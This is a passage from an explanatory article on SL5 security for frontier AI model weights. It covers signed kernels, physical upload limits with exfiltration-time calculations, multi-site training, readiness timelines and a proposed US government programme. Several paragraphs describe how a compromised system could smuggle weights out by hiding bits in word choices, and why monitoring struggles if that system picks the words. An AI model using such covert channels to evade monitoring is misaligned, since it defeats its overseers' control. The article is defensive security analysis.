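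- Larger pieces: 60 / 1.6 = about 38 times too slow

Large models would need dedicated circuits to encrypt these links, and NVIDIA says its newer systems have them. So a manufacturer with suitable hardware might be able to add sequence checks through firmware, without waiting years for a new chip. But only the manufacturer can sign that firmware, and nobody has shown that the method works on a modern system with many accelerators.

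The design also leaves the model's layer structure visible to the host, and it doesn't protect against side channels. If an approved operator has a bug that copies weights into the answer, the chip will still run that operator, because the operator sequence is the one the developer approved.

### Fewer and larger programs

The second defence gives the host fewer GPU programs, called *kernels*, to combine. A kernel often does a single step, but engineers can merge many steps into one *fused kernel*, which is already a common way to make models run faster. If a fused kernel takes in a question and returns only the finished answer, the host can't stop it halfway to collect the result of one layer.

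Suppose the host can choose from 20 small operations. The number of ways to run five in a row is:

20⁵ = 3.2 million

With two fused kernels, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences of five kernels. The developer has a realistic chance of verifying that none of them leaks weights, but it must also consider the data the host supplies and where each kernel writes its results.

Thiergart and colleagues say this approach doesn't require the chip manufacturer's involvement but may be harder for the developer to implement. The first claim is only partly true on current NVIDIA hardware. The developer can write the fused kernels without the manufacturer, but the accelerator still has to refuse every other program, and on Blackwell that check depends on the CPU's TEE.

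Neither defence suits all the work in an enclave. Inference repeats almost the same calculation each time, so a developer can approve it once. Research into a model's internal workings is harder to protect, because researchers stop the calculation partway and read out the results, which a thief would also do. The draft lists as an open question whether both methods are feasible for training, fine-tuning and this kind of research.

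### A limit on outgoing data

If code checks fail, the draft relies on a device at the enclave's boundary that physically limits the rate of outgoing data. The device could be as simple as a slow cable. Software inside the enclave can't raise the limit, so it holds even if an attacker controls every accelerator.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that model weights are very large files, while most secrets, such as emails or source code, are small. A developer might therefore be able to send users all the answers they need while keeping the total outgoing data too small to include the weights. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Anthropic already uses limits on outgoing data in ASL-3 security, the protections it applies to its more capable models. This shows that the limits can work alongside a commercial service,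 but it doesn't show that they would stop the most capable states.

Take a model with one trillion parameters of one byte each:

10¹² × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits

The table shows how long an attacker would need to send all of it, with and without first compressing each weight to half a byte.

| Limit on outgoing data | One byte per weight | Half a byte per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
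| 16 Mbit/s | 5.8 days | 2.9 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

At 100 kbit/s, a developer that replaces its model every six months would lose at most a fifth of the uncompressed weights before they became outdated. At 1 Mbit/s, copying all the weights would take three months. The security team could notice the theft in that time only if someone was watching, so the draft adds monitoring of traffic volumes and patterns.

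Compressing the weights below half a byte each reduces the model's quality somewhat, but a thief may accept that. A thief could also try to train a smaller copy inside the enclave and send that instead. A copy with 100 billion half-byte parameters would take 4.6 days to send at 1 Mbit/s. But the thief would first have to run an unapproved training job, so requiring signed code also makes the data limit more effective.

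The limit doesn't protect small secrets, since a 256-bit key takes less than three milliseconds to send at 100 kbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues also state that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and they haven't yet set a figure for the limit.

### What the limit would do to a public service

A public service sends out a lot of data legitimately. Suppose it produces a million tokens per second, enough for 20,000 people to receive answers at 50 tokens per second each. At 16 bits per token, it needs:

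1,000,000 × 16 = 16 Mbit/s

The same channel could carry out the whole trillion-parameter model in about six days.

An attacker who filled the channel with weights would leave the users without answers, and people would notice within minutes. A careful attacker would hide the data inside normal-looking answers, for instance by choosing between two equally good words. One hidden bit per token gives 1 Mbit/s, so the theft would take 93 days. The draft includes monitoring for such hidden messages, but the monitoring would be difficult if the compromised system also chose the words.

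The developer can reduce the data it needs to send. Text compresses well, so the same answers might fit into a quarter of the bits, raising the minimum time for the theft from six days to 23. Many recent models also write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and these can stay inside. If the model writes nine hidden tokens for each one the user sees, the service needs only 1.6 Mbit/s for the same amount of computing, and the theft takes at least 58 days. A comment under Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) on the forum LessWrong makes a similar point about OpenAI's early reasoning models. Another comment says that a slow enough channel would force attackers into physical theft.

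Spreading the service over ten data centres, each with a tenth of the outbound data limit, doesn't help much. Each site holds a full copy of the weights, so an attacker who can break into all ten with the same software flaw can take a different tenth of the weights from each.

The draft avoids the problem by excluding public services, since nothing on an SL5 network may connect to the outside. Thiergart in 2025 called it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5.

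RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes sites that only run finished models, with strict separation between their parts and formal proofs for critical components. *Data diodes*, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction, control the connections. RAND says developers can build such sites now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. But the software in them is fixed, connections are few and hardly anyone may enter, so they wouldn't suit a chatbot for the general public. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

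Internal use needs far less bandwidth. A person reads perhaps six tokens per second, so a thousand researchers reading without a break would need:

1,000 × 6 × 16 = 96 kbit/s

That fits within the strictest limit in the table. Programs that read the model's output are harder to accommodate because they read much faster than people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving such programs into the enclave, or having the best model send out only a short experiment plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

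### Training across several sites

The limit is a bigger obstacle for companies that train one model in several data centres. During training, the sites repeatedly exchange *gradients*, lists of numbers used to adjust the model's weights. Each weight has one number, so a full exchange is about as large as the model. At 1 Mbit/s and one byte per number, a single exchange for a model with a trillion weights would take 93 days, and training needs many thousands of exchanges.

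The draft keeps each weight enclave in one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Data too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example in which sites train separately and exchange drives once a day. This might work for methods that need little coordination, but they accept that it could make training across sites infeasible.

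They may relax the rule if someone can show that long-distance links protected by several encryption devices in a row are safe against a state. The rule also creates a security risk, because couriers would regularly carry drives large enough to hold the whole model. A developer with enough power and space at one site would do better to train there.

### Ready by 2028 or 2029

The Task Force wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to adopt it now. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028 as one reason for this timeline.

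Companies have far to go. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some working on parts of SL4. She thought the effort was about three years late.

Chips will probably determine the schedule, because a manufacturer can't change the circuits after *tape-out*, when it sends the finished design to the foundry. Developers therefore have to ask for security features while the manufacturer is still planning the chip. The draft tells them to put requirements such as accelerator-controlled memory isolation and tamper protection into the purchase contract. If a manufacturer needs, for example, three years from architecture to large-scale production, a request made when the draft appeared in March 2026 would produce chips in 2029, at the end of the period, leaving no time to redo a failed first attempt.

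### A government programme

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report on model weights, doubts that companies will do this alone. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that a developer bears only part of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in the meantime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't.

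Nevo proposes a US government programme of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. It would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as intelligence on threats. The hardware part has four main elements:

- Agencies would release or license protections against tampering and emissions that they have so far kept to themselves.
- Government laboratories would give companies a place to test AI hardware against physical attacks.
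- Research agencies would pay for new secure components and develop them far enough to interest manufacturers.
- The Commerce Department would map the supply chain down to individual components and shipping routes.

Releasing existing government technology could save the most time, because the government has decades of experience with equipment that an enemy may capture. But agencies have kept some of this technology secret, and once it is in commercial accelerators, foreign states can buy the chips and study it.

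Nevo suggests starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train large ones. They could serve government customers and, in an emergency, house a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run with companies, much like the US national laboratories. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't use.

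Nevo says the full-scale sites would cost "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no breakdown. That is many times the $1 billion ceiling for a single top-level attack, but the money would also pay for working data centres, and the sites would have to withstand many attacks over many years. It is not known how much of the total would go to security, or how much slower research would cost.

The idea still had support at the end of 2026. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies.

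### Doubts about the plan

One of the draft's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. If they aren't, the rest of the design would still help against remote attackers, but an insider who got past the guards would face fewer obstacles.

Government agencies accredit their own secure rooms, but the draft lets a company's chief security officer or site manager certify that the company meets the rules. That person may be under pressure to approve a building the company needs. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate gives any meaningful assurance. An outside inspector or regular test attacks would be more convincing, and Nevo's proposal includes regular test attacks.

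Private companies also can't vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can. The draft uses a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but companies can check it only against sources they can legally access. Thiergart considers the official clearance process too slow for AI companies to use instead, and many of their technical staff aren't US citizens.

Companies' most likely objection is that SL5 would slow their research too much. Researchers couldn't try code directly on the best model, and every change in an enclave would need testing and a signature. Thiergart warned that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The draft's answer is to apply the strictest rules only to the weights and let people work in shielded offices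 in ordinary cities.

Nevo replies that preparing for SL5 doesn't in itself slow anyone down, because companies can develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. This is largely right for research and pilot sites, but less convincing for buildings and chips, which companies have to pay for in advance. Switching to SL5 would also slow a company's work at a bad time. The company would most need SL5 when its models were close to automating AI research, which is also when a few months' lead over its rivals would be most valuable.
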